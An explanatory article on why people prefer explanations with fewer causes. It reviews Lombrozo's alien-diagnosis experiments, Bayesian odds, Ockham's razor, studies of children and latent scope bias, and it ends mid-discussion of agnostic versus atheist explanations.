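# Preference for Simpler Explanations and Latent Scope Bias

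## What does it mean for one explanation to be simpler or broader than another?

The simplicity preference is the tendency to judge an explanation with fewer causes more satisfying or more probable than its rival. Latent scope bias is the tendency to rate an explanation lower because it predicts effects that nobody has checked. Psychologists often study both with small invented cases, where participants have little prior knowledge to rely on.

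Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked people to diagnose an alien called Treda, who has sore minttels (an invented body part) and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. Doctors know of no other cause of either symptom. Treda may therefore have the syndrome alone or both the disease and the infection, and either diagnosis explains both symptoms. People face the same choice when they explain a chatbot's behaviour, which they can attribute to one familiar process, such as autocomplete, or to several causes working together. A general preference for fewer causes could lead them to choose the single process before they look at the evidence.

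### Counting causes and counting effects

"Simple" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from parsimony, which concerns the things the theory posits. Parsimony itself can mean few kinds of thing or few individual things. The experiments use a narrower measure that is much easier to apply: Lombrozo counts the causes an explanation invokes, and the explanation with the lower count is the simpler one. The syndrome has a cause count of one, and the disease with the infection has a cause count of two. (A later measure counts only root causes, those that the explanation itself leaves unexplained, but in Treda's case the totals come out the same.)

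A diagram can show the difference, with causes in the top row, effects in the bottom row, and an arrow from each cause to whatever it produces. Both explanations have the same bottom row, sore minttels and purple spots. The syndrome is a single dot at the top with arrows to both effects, while the disease and the infection are two dots, each with an arrow to a different effect.

Scope concerns the bottom row. The observed scope of an explanation is the number of observed effects it accounts for. The syndrome has an observed scope of two, and so do the disease and the infection together. Morad's disease alone has an observed scope of one, and is a poor diagnosis because it leaves the spots unexplained. Philosophers generally count observed scope in an explanation's favour. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, cite Paul Thagard's rule that, other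 things being equal, a hypothesis that explains two pieces of evidence is preferable to one that explains a single piece.

Khemlani and colleagues introduced the idea of latent scope, which covers the effects that an explanation predicts but whose presence or absence is unknown. In one of their cases, a disease called Vellereum always leads to abnormal levels of alanine in the blood, and another called Pythium always leads to abnormal levels of both alanine and valine. The patient's alanine is abnormal, but the laboratory has not yet returned the valine result. Each diagnosis names one cause and accounts for one observed effect, so the two are equal in cause count and observed scope. Vellereum is the narrow explanation and Pythium the broad one, because only Pythium also predicts abnormal valine, which has not been confirmed or ruled out.

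"Narrow" and "broad" refer only to unobserved effects, so a narrow explanation can still cover everything observed. A missing result is also different from a negative one. A normal valine level would rule out Pythium, and an abnormal level would rule out Vellereum as the complete explanation, but an unknown level is not evidence for either disease.

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to count the effects an explanation predicts. Khemlani and colleagues imagine a woman, Lois, who paints her nails in the shower. She may have obsessive-compulsive disorder, or she may be afraid of spilling polish on an antique bathroom rug. The disorder would also predict repeated hand-washing, checking of locks and many other habits, while fear for the rug predicts little beyond precautions with nail polish. The disorder is clearly the broader explanation, even though nobody could say exactly how many effects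 either one predicts.

### When one cause is more probable than two

None of these counts settles which explanation is more likely to be true. For that, three probabilities matter. The prior probability of an explanation is how probable it is before anyone takes the effects into account; for a disease, the natural starting point is its base rate, meaning how common it is in the relevant population. The likelihood is how probable the observed effects would be if the explanation were true. The posterior probability is how probable the explanation is once the effects are taken into account. Bayes' rule connects the three, and for a contest between two explanations it is easiest to use in the form of odds:

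posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H₁ and H₂ for the explanations, E for the observed effects and the upright bar for "given":

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = ( P(H₁) / P(H₂) ) × ( P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂) )

Suppose that the syndrome, the disease and the infection each affect 20% of aliens, and that having one makes no difference to the chance of having another. The prior probability of the syndrome is 20%. The prior probability of the disease and the infection together is 20% of 20%, or 4%. The prior odds are therefore 20% to 4%, or 5:1, for one cause over two. Each explanation, if true, makes both symptoms certain, so both likelihoods are 1 and so is their ratio. The posterior odds are still 5:1. Treda's symptoms rule out plenty of other possibilities, but between these two explanations they do nothing, and the whole of the single cause's advantage comes from the priors.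 (The figures are for agnostic explanations, which leave other causes open; atheist explanations, which state that the other causes are absent, would give 4:1 here, and no advantage at all once each condition reached half the population.)

Explanations with fewer causes are often more probable, mainly because each additional independent cause multiplies the prior by a number below one. If an explanation needed three causes at 20% each, its prior would be 0.8%, and the prior of an explanation with a single cause at 20% would be 25 times as high. Lombrozo applies the point to an earlier experiment by Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall, whose participants had to explain why a woman named Cheryl was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. She might be pregnant, or she might have mononucleosis, have stopped exercising and have a stomach virus. Pregnancy could be much rarer than any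 one of those three conditions and still be more probable than all of them together. People who choose pregnancy may prefer simplicity, or they may just as well be judging the odds correctly, and their choice alone doesn't show which.

However, the advantage depends on how common the causes are. In one of Lombrozo's scenarios, 50 of 750 aliens have the condition that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 have the conditions that cause one symptom each. If those two conditions are independent, about 100 aliens should have both, so two causes are twice as probable as one. With 610 and 620 cases instead of 268 and 280, about 504 aliens should have both, and the odds are roughly 10:1 in favour of two causes. The causal drawings are the same, but the two causes are now so common that finding them together is unsurprising.

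A combination of causes can never be more probable than one of its parts, so cause A is always at least as probable as causes A and B together. Lombrozo finds this comparison in most of the social psychology on the subject. Treda's doctor, however, has to compare the syndrome (A) with the combination of the disease and the infection (B and C). Because the syndrome is not part of that combination, logic alone does not determine which explanation is more probable.

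An explanation with several causes is also more probable when those causes tend to occur together than when they are independent. If half of the aliens with Morad's disease also had a Humel infection, the prior probability of having both would be 10% instead of 4%, and the single cause's advantage would shrink from 5:1 to 2:1.

Two causes can also be the more probable explanation because they fit the data better, as measured by the likelihood ratio. If all three base rates are still 20% but only one in ten aliens with the syndrome has both symptoms, the prior odds still favor the syndrome 5:1. The likelihood ratio is now 1:10, so the posterior odds are 1:2. Two causes are more probable despite being a more complicated explanation with a lower prior, because the syndrome rarely produces both symptoms.

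In some everyday cases, a single cause cannot explain the outcome. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* gives the example of a thriving plant, which typically needs good soil, enough sun and enough water. Citing only the sun would be simpler, but it would not explain the plant's health.

### Ockham's razor and inference to the best explanation

The advice to prefer fewer causes is much older than psychological research on the subject. Its best-known form is Ockham's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity" (quoted in Sober, 2026, *Ockham's Razor*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Isaac Newton's version in the *Principia* is specifically about causes. He wrote that investigators should admit only causes that are "both true and sufficient to explain" what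 people observe. Lombrozo follows Newton's version when counting causes.

Both versions are conditional, since Ockham allows plurality where it is needed and Newton requires sufficient causes. Modern statements usually add "other things being equal". If a doctor knows nothing about base rates, the razor favors Tritchet's syndrome. But if the doctor knows that the disease and the infection are each present in four out of five aliens and the syndrome in one out of fifteen, other things are not equal, and diagnosing both the disease and the infection is consistent with the razor.

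It is less clear why the razor should be a guide to truth. Newton's reason was that "Nature is pleased with simplicity", which few scientists would now offer as an argument. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations a higher prior probability. Karl Popper objected that every straight line is also a parabola, one whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so "the law is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". Jeffreys's proposal can survive this objection if parabolas must have a nonzero squared term. Sober doubts that one justification covers every use of the razor. When two events are correlated, for instance, it is often reasonable to infer a common cause, but the inference rests on empirical assumptions about the subject, not on a general preference for economy. That seems right, and the arithmetic of Treda's case supports it,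 because whether the single cause is the more probable explanation depends on its base rate.

Philosophers mostly read Occam's razor as advice about which kinds of thing to believe in, such as a new force or a new sort of particle. Treda's doctor, by contrast, already accepts that all three conditions exist and only has to decide which of them this alien has. Lombrozo points out that a principle that holds for kinds may not hold for individual cases.

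Simplicity also has a place in a more general account of reasoning called "inference to the best explanation", a phrase the philosopher Gilbert Harman coined in 1965. According to Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, one may infer a theory from some data if it explains them better than any competing theory one has considered. On this view, scientists concluded that smoking causes lung cancer because coincidence would explain the higher rate of cancer among smokers much less well. Harman said little about what makes one explanation better than another. The two-sentence passage quoted in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* compares hypotheses by how simple they are, how plausible they are, how much they explain, and how far they were made up to fit the case.

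The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be "the best of a bad lot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) treats this as a serious problem for the textbook version of the rule, which compares a few candidates and concludes that the best one is true. Similarly, two explanations with odds of 5:1 between them can both be improbable if a third has been left out. Treda's case avoids this problem only because the scenario states that nothing else is known to cause the symptoms.

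### The most satisfying explanation and the most probable one

Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguishes two senses of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true, and the loveliest is the one that would, if true, provide the most understanding. Lipton illustrates the difference with the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", which is almost certainly correct but hardly an explanation.

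People can also judge a longer story more probable than a shorter one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how probable it was that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. People gave a higher probability when the question added that the break followed a Soviet invasion of Poland. The longer story has to be less probable because it requires both the invasion and the break, but Lombrozo suggests that it seemed more likely because the invasion supplies a reason for the break.

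Lipton argues that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, which can be reasonable when better information is missing. But someone who does this may answer a question about one with a judgment about the other. When the base rates favour two causes by 10:1, calling the syndrome the more probable diagnosis is an error about probability, but finding it more satisfying is not. Lombrozo mostly asked participants for the "most satisfying" explanation, to avoid suggesting that probability was the right criterion, but asked one group for the "most likely" explanation instead. Khemlani and colleagues asked for the most satisfying explanation in one experiment and for ratings of likelihood in others.

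## Do people choose fewer causes when the numbers favour more?

Read and Marcus-Newhall's 1993 study of whether Cheryl was pregnant could not answer this question, because the numbers in it never favoured more causes. They were testing a prediction from Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, that people prefer explanations with fewer propositions. Participants rated pregnancy above the three-cause explanation, whether they judged how probable the explanations were or how good. They were also asked how probable each cause was. As Lombrozo points out, the product of the three causes' probabilities was lower in every case than the probability participants gave the single cause.

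The following year David Lagnado, in a master's thesis at the University of Birmingham, separated the number of causes from their probability. A patient had two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both, or two other diseases had caused one each. Lagnado told participants the probability of having the first disease and the probability of having the other two together. Most participants preferred whichever explanation was more probable, and found the two equally good when the probabilities were equal. None preferred the single disease when it was less probable.

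This result suggests that people do not, but the participants were 20 graduate students in computer science, and each saw the same problem three times with only the probabilities changed. The repetition probably led them to suspect that the probabilities were what mattered, a weakness Lagnado acknowledged. The thesis left open what people do when they see a single case and have to combine the frequencies themselves.

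### Alien diseases, with and without frequencies

Lombrozo's experiments with Treda address that gap. In the first, 48 students read one of two versions. One version gave no frequencies, and 96% of its readers chose Tritchet's syndrome from six answers, which also included the disease and the infection together. In the other version, two conditions each caused both symptoms. One affected about 50 of the planet's 750 aliens and the other about 73, and 92% of readers chose the more common condition.

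Of the students who chose the syndrome, 17% mentioned simplicity, 39% said the syndrome was enough to explain both symptoms, and another 39% thought an alien was more likely to have one disease than two. The last group may well have been right, since someone given no frequencies can reasonably assume that the three conditions are about equally common and that none is very common.

Lombrozo therefore supplied the frequencies in the second experiment. Each of 144 students read one of eight versions, with 18 students per version. The syndrome always affected 50 of the 750 aliens, while the other two conditions ranged from 50 aliens each to 610 and 620. The questionnaire did not say how many aliens had both of these conditions, so the students had to estimate or calculate it. One version used the frequencies from the earlier example, with 268 cases of Morad's disease and 280 of a Humel infection.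 If the two are independent, the pair has a probability of about 13% (268/750 × 280/750), twice the syndrome's 7%. (These probabilities include aliens who have any of the remaining conditions as well. Excluding those aliens would widen the pair's lead.) Of the students who read this version, 67% chose the syndrome as the most satisfying explanation. Even when the pair was ten times as probable as the syndrome, 39% (seven of 18) chose the syndrome. Fewer students chose it as the pair became more probable, so they were taking some account of the frequencies. But across all eight versions 71% chose the syndrome, although the pair was more probable in six of them.

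About half of the students cited probability to justify their choice, and that proportion hardly changed from version to version. When the syndrome was probable, these students called it the more probable explanation. As the pair became more probable relative to the syndrome, more of them said this of the pair. Lombrozo concludes that many students were trying to judge probability, and that the number of causes affected their judgment.

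Neither poor arithmetic nor misreading seems to explain much of the result. Most of the students (69%) solved a separate problem that required the same kind of multiplication, and solving it was only weakly correlated with choosing the pair (0.15 in the versions where the pair was more probable). Seventeen students may have taken "never causes spots" to mean that the disease prevents spots, but excluding them changed the result little.

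A harder problem is that students may not have treated the diseases as independent. If they believed that having the disease made the infection less likely, the pair would be rarer than the multiplication implies, and the syndrome might be the right choice. Lombrozo asked 20 undergraduates whether having one disease makes a second more or less likely, and they split evenly. But in an earlier study, *Simplicity in Explanation* (Lombrozo and Rutstein, 2004), 80% of 20 students answered "less likely" when asked about two diseases "with similar symptoms". To test whether this belief mattered, Lombrozo and Rutstein wrote a matching problem about books that teach aliens facts. They chose books because 80% of the same students thought that someone who has read one book is more likely to have read another on a similar topic. At odds of 2:3, 11 of the 24 students in each version chose the single cause.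 So beliefs about independence do not seem to explain the preference, though a moderate difference could go undetected in groups of 24.

### Where the estimate of 4 to 1 comes from

The students might have given the frequencies too little weight, or they might have weighed them properly after giving the single cause a head start. Lombrozo used logistic regression, a standard method for modelling a choice between two options, to tell these apart. The equation is:

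ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(R)

Here p is the share of students who choose one cause, and R is the odds of one cause over two, calculated from the frequencies. If p always equalled the posterior probability of one cause, a would be 0 and b would be 1, so at odds of 1:2 a third of the students would choose one cause. If students underweighted the frequencies, b would be below 1, and if they favoured one cause even at equal odds, a would be above 0.

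The estimates were about 1.31 for a and 0.80 for b, and b was not reliably different from 1. Converted from the log scale, 1.31 is a factor of 3.7, which Lombrozo rounds to 4, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. As a group, the students chose as if the odds for the single cause were about four times what the frequencies implied. At 1:2, multiplying by four gives odds of 4:2, so about two thirds should choose the syndrome, and 67% did. At 1:10, it gives 4:10, or 29%, somewhat below the actual 39%.

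Lombrozo also expresses the factor as a prior probability of about 79% for the simpler explanation (3.7/4.7). "Prior" is used unusually here to mean what people believe before they use the base rates, which then serve as evidence.

The 4 to 1 estimate describes the group and may not hold for each student, because the regression treats the share of people who choose an explanation as if it were a degree of belief. If every student wanted the more probable explanation, all of them would choose the pair at 1:2, and the share choosing the syndrome would be 0% rather than a third. Because each student saw only one version, the data cannot show whether a typical student favours one cause by a factor of four. The group may have included some students who always choose the syndrome, some who multiply and some who judge by eye. The estimate is also imprecise. Lombrozo and Rutstein, with 137 students,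 estimated about 4 too, with an interval from 1.4 to 9.

### Learning the frequencies from cases

Outside questionnaires, people mostly learn base rates from experience. In Lombrozo's third experiment, 108 students watched ten computer screens, each for two seconds, which showed a total of 75 aliens, some with a visible sign of the first condition. The second and third conditions were then shown in the same way. The students never saw a number. Each of the four versions had 27 students, and the table compares these students' choices with those of the students who had read the frequencies.

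| Odds, one cause : two causes | Aliens in 750 with the syndrome | Aliens in 750 with both other conditions, if independent | Chose one cause after reading frequencies | Chose one cause after seeing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 50 | 3 | 94% | 96% |
| 9:10 | 50 | 56 | 89% | 59% |
| 1:2 | 50 | 100 | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 50 | 504 | 39% | 41% |

The two columns are close except at 9:10, where far fewer students chose the syndrome after seeing cases. The estimated prior for the single cause was 68%, or about 2 to 1, and the students slightly underweighted the frequencies. The 4 to 1 estimate therefore depends on how people learn the frequencies, and there is little reason to apply it to other settings.

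Afterwards, Lombrozo asked the students how common each condition was. Their estimates were accurate on average, except that students who had chosen the syndrome overestimated how common it was. The true figure was just under 7%. At 1:2, students who had chosen the syndrome put it at 19%, and students who had chosen the pair put it at 8%. At 1:10, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The difference at 1:10 is not statistically significant by itself, but the effect is clear when both versions are analysed together. The two groups gave similar estimates for the disease and the infection, so those who chose the syndrome were not just worse at estimating.

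At 1:2, the error was large enough to make choosing one cause look right. The pair had a probability of about 13%, so one cause would have been more likely if the syndrome had really affected 19% of aliens. At 1:10, the pair's probability was about 67%, so the pair would still have been far more likely even if the 29% estimate for the syndrome had been correct.

Lombrozo argues that choosing the syndrome led students to remember it as more common than it was. The reverse is also possible, since students who already overestimated the syndrome had more reason to choose it. Lombrozo replies that an unrelated tendency to overestimate should appear in all four versions, whereas the inflated estimates appeared only in the two where the syndrome was quite improbable. This is suggestive, but at 15:1 only one of the 27 students chose the pair, which left almost nobody to compare the others with, so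 the reply depends mostly on the 9:10 version.

### When people know how often the causes occur together

In the fourth experiment, Lombrozo did the multiplication for the students. At odds of 2:3, where 250 aliens had one condition and 220 had the other, the questionnaire stated that about 73 had both. 17% of students chose the syndrome, compared with 61% at the same odds in the second experiment.

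The extra information may have hinted to students that the experiment was about probability. Lombrozo therefore left out the joint frequency for a second group and hinted at probability by asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. In this group 46% chose the syndrome, reliably more than 17% but not reliably less than 61%. The control is imperfect because the word "likely" doesn't point students to the exact comparison that matters, as the joint frequency does. Still, the result fits Lagnado's, since Lagnado's participants also knew the joint probability. People seem to rely on the number of causes mainly when they don't know how probable the combination is.

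Because the 46% were judging likelihood, their choice was an error about probability. Some of them may have been unable to do the calculation, since in this group, unlike the others, students who chose the syndrome were also more likely to get the separate multiplication problem wrong (a correlation of 0.51).

A Japanese study also found no preference for fewer causes when participants knew the joint probability. In *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020) described invented patients to 221 students at Nagoya University and asked how probable each diagnosis was, from 0 to 100%. Some diagnoses named one disease and others two. The stated prior was 10, 20 or 30%, and for two diseases it was the probability of having both, so a second disease did not lower it. The number of causes made no detectable difference to the ratings.

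Shimojo and colleagues then repeated the task with 211 other students, after explaining what simplicity means (without saying that simpler explanations are better). This time simplicity had a small effect, which was statistically significant in two of the three versions. Shimojo and colleagues infer that the first group may have lacked the concept of simplicity. It seems at least as likely that the second group assumed they were supposed to use simplicity because they had just been taught about it.

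In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) returned to the harder task, in which participants learn base rates from many examples and nobody tells them which explanation is most probable. Participants again preferred explanations with fewer causes, and evidence about probability weakened that preference but did not eliminate it.

### Children

Young children also show the preference, in a task where adults do not. In *Occam's Rattle*, Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012) used a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip in the toy's bin turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter counted the chips into a container with the child, checked that the child remembered what each colour did, and poured the chips into an opaque bag. The experimenter then knocked the bag towards the bin, pretending it was an accident, and the light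 and the fan came on. The experimenter said that "one or two chips" might have fallen in and asked the child what they were.

The analysis covered 64 children, mostly aged four and five, and 64 adults. There was always one blue chip, while the number of red and green chips varied. The table shows how many people chose each answer.

| Red and green chips | Odds, one cause : two causes | Children: blue | Children: red and green | Children: other | Adults: blue | Adults: red and green |
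|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 1:1 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 of each | 1:2 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 12 of each | 1:4 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 18 of each | 1:6 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 15 |

At even odds, the children favoured the single chip over the pair by 8 to 1. They chose the pair more often as it became more probable, but at 1:6 nearly a third still chose the single chip. The adults had no reliable preference at even odds and overwhelmingly chose the pair in the other versions, so probability alone can account for their answers.

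The "1:1" ratio counts every spill that includes the blue chip, even if a second chip fell in with it. The probability that the blue chip fell in alone was 1 in 14, compared with 3 in 14 for a red and a green chip. An adult who took "a blue chip" to mean "only a blue chip" was therefore right to prefer the pair, and a child who chose the blue chip on that reading was choosing an explanation a third as likely as the pair, not equally likely.

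Bonawitz and Lombrozo think the adults may have been able to work out which answer was more probable, and so not needed simplicity as a guide. That would fit the effect of stating joint frequencies.

Children might also name two chips more often because there are more chips in the container, or they might match the chips to the colours of the toy, which had a red light and a green fan. A second experiment addressed both possibilities with 37 chips in every version and new colours. It also replaced the accident with a mechanical claw that picked up one chip or two equally often. At even odds, 10 of 20 children chose the single chip and 5 chose the pair. At 1:6, 6 chose the single chip and 13 chose the pair. The pattern is similar, though a lead of 10 to 5 would be weak evidence of a preference on its own. The children then repeated the task with different odds, and more than half gave the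 same answer as before. Bonawitz and Lombrozo analysed only the first answers and describe children's sensitivity to simplicity and probability as possibly quite fragile.

Walker, Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of explaining on children's preference for simpler hypotheses*, tested whether the preference grows when children have to explain something. They showed 180 children aged four to six a picture of a four-part carrot garden. Two parts had red soil, and the carrot from each was sick. The red soil could have harmed both carrots, or a broken sprinkler could have harmed one and a shady tree the other. Half of the children had to say why the carrots were sick, and the other half only whether they were sick. The children then made four predictions about a second garden, where the sprinkler and the tree were in brown soil instead. Each prediction that fitted the soil explanation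 scored one point, so guessing would give an average of 2.

| Age | Average score after explaining | Average score after reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Only the five-year-olds benefited from explaining. Of the 30 who explained, 11 used the soil for all four predictions and 1 used the sprinkler and the tree for all four. Of the 30 who only reported, 7 used the soil throughout and 10 used the sprinkler and the tree. Explaining seems to have helped even though only 37% of the five-year-olds named the soil as the cause.

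The four-year-olds' scores are hard to reconcile with the chip study, in which children of that age preferred one cause. Walker and colleagues suspect that the four-year-olds did not know enough about plants to recognise the two explanations, which is plausible, since 73% of those who had to explain gave an answer that fitted neither. The study also gives no information on how common bad soil, broken sprinklers or shade are, so it cannot show children choosing against the numbers. And because the soil is the only single cause that explains both sick carrots, a child who considered one cause at a time would have chosen it for its greater observed scope, without any preference for simplicity.

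### Students, invented diseases and other samples

Most of the adults in these experiments were university students, and those in Lombrozo's experiments came from what the paper calls an elite university. The groups were small, often 16 to 27 people per version, so any one percentage could easily change by ten points or more if the experiment were repeated. Lombrozo is an author of most of the studies.

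Later studies used larger samples. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo ran three studies with 982 people in the United States and again found a preference for one cause where two were more probable. They attribute this to a tendency to ignore absent causes, and describe the preference as fairly robust in tasks of this type. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo tested 544 adults and found that the strength of the preference varied with causal structure and probability information. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes seven experiments with 2,820 participants by a separate group at the University of Waterloo. That group mainly examined why simple explanations appeal to people, and links the preference to a liking for efficiency.

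The tasks are artificial, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Participants know every possible cause, each cause always produces its effects, and in the alien experiments the possible answers are printed on the page. Lombrozo suggests that the preference may be much stronger in ordinary life, where people have to think of the explanations themselves and may never think of a combination of causes. However, the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* contrasts the carrot study with work by Zemla and colleagues, in which readers gave higher ratings to the more complex explanations from Reddit, possibly because real causes do not always produce their effects.

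There is also little evidence from other cultures. Of these studies, only Lagnado's thesis and the Nagoya study are known to come from outside North America. Participants in both knew the joint probabilities, so neither study can show whether people in Britain or Japan would choose one cause over a more probable pair if they had to combine the frequencies themselves.

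## Why do people favour fewer causes?

Any answer depends on whether people count every cause in an explanation or only the root causes, meaning those that the explanation leaves unexplained. The two counts are the same in Treda's case but differ when one cause produces another. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* gives the example of Billy, who is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. If depression caused both, there are three causes but only one root cause. If the insomnia and poor appetite arose independently, there are two causes, and both are root causes.

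### Total causes or root causes

Pacer and Lombrozo ran four online experiments to test which count predicts people's choices. In the first, some participants learned about a chain of alien diseases, in which Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which causes two symptoms. Others learned about a diamond-shaped structure, in which Hummel's disease can cause both Tritchet's and Morad's disease, which together cause the symptoms. In either structure, aliens can also develop Tritchet's or Morad's disease without Hummel's.

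Participants then chose the most satisfying explanation for Treda's symptoms. The longer explanation began with Hummel's disease. In the shorter one, Treda did not have Hummel's disease and had developed the other disease or diseases independently.

| Structure | Explanation | Total causes | Root causes | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Longer: Hummel's caused Tritchet's | 2 | 1 | 44% |
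| Chain | Shorter: Tritchet's alone | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Diamond | Longer: Hummel's caused Tritchet's and Morad's | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| Diamond | Shorter: Tritchet's and Morad's, independently | 2 | 2 | 17% |

Participants split almost evenly on the chain, where both explanations have the same number of root causes, and strongly favoured the longer explanation of the diamond, which has one root cause instead of two. Someone who wanted as few causes as possible in total would have chosen the shorter explanation in both structures. However, each group had only 18 people, and participants may just have thought that two diseases seldom occur together by coincidence.

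In the second experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo showed participants how often the diseases occurred together. The 291 participants saw 120 aliens, in groups of ten shown for three and a half seconds each, with coloured boxes marking each alien's diseases. In one version of the diamond, 36 aliens had Tritchet's and Morad's without Hummel's, and 18 had all three, so the shorter explanation was twice as likely. If people had chosen in proportion to these frequencies, 33% would have picked the longer explanation, but 69% did. Across all five versions of the diamond, people chose as if the explanation with one root cause had a prior probability of 69%, very close to the 68% Lombrozo had estimated for students who learned frequencies from cases. On the chain, people chose in line with the frequencies and showed no sign of preferring either explanation.

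Few participants seem to have known that they favoured fewer root causes. Only 25 people in this experiment mentioned simplicity when justifying their choice, and 22 of them had chosen the shorter explanation. When people call an explanation simple, they may mean that it has fewer causes in total, even though their choices depend on the number of root causes.

Lombrozo had found that students who chose the syndrome against the odds also overestimated how common it was, but the overestimate could have come first. Pacer and Lombrozo designed the third experiment to test whether choosing an explanation distorts people's memory of the frequencies. Some of the 168 participants estimated the frequencies before they heard about Treda, and the rest chose an explanation first. When the cases favoured neither explanation, people who picked the single root cause gave estimates that favoured it by about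 23 more aliens if they chose first than if they estimated first, going by the regression coefficients. The difference was only about 5 aliens when the cases were 3:1 against the single root cause, and there was no reliable difference when they were 3:1 in its favour. So committing to an explanation seems to distort memory, at least when the evidence is balanced.

Only 43% to 57% of the online recruits in each experiment passed the reading checks, so these results come from the more attentive participants. Pacer and Lombrozo found much the same pattern when they repeated the analyses with looser checks.

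### The number of causes as a cue to probability

People may use the number of causes as a clue to how probable an explanation is. *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) examines three ways this could work. Someone explaining symptoms without knowing the base rates might guess that one disease has a higher prior probability than two. They might also guess that one disease would be more likely to produce the symptoms (a higher likelihood). Or they might judge the posterior probability directly from the number of causes, without estimating the prior or the likelihood.

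In their first study, 233 adults in the United States read alien diagnosis problems that gave no frequencies. Some rated how probable each explanation was, and others how satisfying it was, on scales from 0 to 100. Everyone then estimated the priors and likelihoods. On average, people gave the single disease a prior of 33% and a likelihood of 81%, compared with 23% and 66% for the pair. Other researchers have found the opposite pattern for likelihoods. People also rated the single disease 36 points higher overall. The differences in priors and likelihoods accounted for only about nine of those points, leaving 27 unexplained by them.

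In the second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave 233 new participants priors and likelihoods, with each set copied from one person in the first study. The table shows how many points higher people rated one cause than two, after controlling for priors and likelihoods.

| Rating | People estimated the numbers themselves | People received the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| How probable | 28 | 13 |
| How satisfying | 28 | 24 |

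Supplying the numbers halved the effect on probability ratings, which suggests that people rely more on the number of causes when the probability is harder to work out. The effect on satisfaction hardly changed. Satisfaction also depended less on the priors. In the second study, a prior ten points higher raised the probability rating by about five points and the satisfaction rating by about two. People therefore seem to favour fewer causes partly for a reason that has little to do with probability.

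The remaining 13 points are harder to interpret. The analysis adds the effects of priors and likelihoods, while Bayes' rule multiplies them, so the analysis could have missed part of their influence. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo checked this by letting the two interact, and the estimate barely changed.

A later preprint, *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, disputes much of this account. It reports that people's priors were biased towards two causes because of mathematical errors. Their judgments of posterior probability were sometimes biased towards one cause, but this bias disappeared when the researchers described the two-cause explanation in a more accessible way, or when participants had seen several similar problems, even though the number of causes stayed the same. The preprint concludes that people may prefer explanations that are easier to process, which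 in these tasks usually happen to have fewer causes.

The 2022 figures fit the preprint's claim about priors better than they may seem to. If people thought that each disease affected about a third of aliens and that the diseases were independent, they should have given the pair a prior of about 11%, but they gave it 23%. A higher prior for one cause is therefore not evidence of a bias towards fewer causes, and the gap between the priors here may have been too small.

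The result about wording is more damaging, because a clearer description shouldn't remove a preference that depends on the count. But ease of processing can't explain everything either. In the diamond, people preferred the longer explanation, with an extra disease and an extra step, and it is hard to see why that would be easier to process. The two sets of experiments used different materials, and nobody seems to have tested whether rewording would also remove the preference for fewer root causes.

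### Ignoring the causes that are absent

In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo propose that people consider the causes an explanation says are present and ignore the ones it says are absent. In one of their scenarios, misplaced spring-plugs make an antique clock run slow and skip hours, worn gears only make it run slow, and a winding malfunction only makes it skip hours. If a clock has both problems, "misplaced spring-plugs" is an agnostic explanation, because it leaves open whether the other causes are also present. "Misplaced spring-plugs, but no worn gears and no winding malfunction" is an atheist explanation.

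The difference can change which explanation is more probable. Suppose the three faults are independent and equally common, and each always produces its effects, so only the priors matter.

| How common each fault is | Type of explanation | One cause | Two causes | Odds, one : two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Agnostic | 20% | 20% × 20% = 4% | 5:1 |
| 20% | Atheist | 20% × 80% × 80% = 12.8% | 20% × 20% × 80% = 3.2% | 4:1 |
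| 80% | Agnostic | 80% | 80% × 80% = 64% | 5:4 |
| 80% | Atheist | 80% × 20% × 20% = 3.2% | 80% × 80% × 20% = 12.8% | 1:4 |

When faults are rare, both types of explanation favour one cause. When they are common, it is unusual for a fault to be absent, and the atheist explanation with one cause needs two absences where its rival needs only one. In general, if each fault has base rate p:

agnostic odds = p / p² = 1/p

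atheist odds = p(1 − p)² / (p²(1 − p)) = (1 − p)/p

The agnostic odds are above 1, and so favour one cause, for any base rate (p) below 100%. The atheist odds favour one cause only when p is below 50%.

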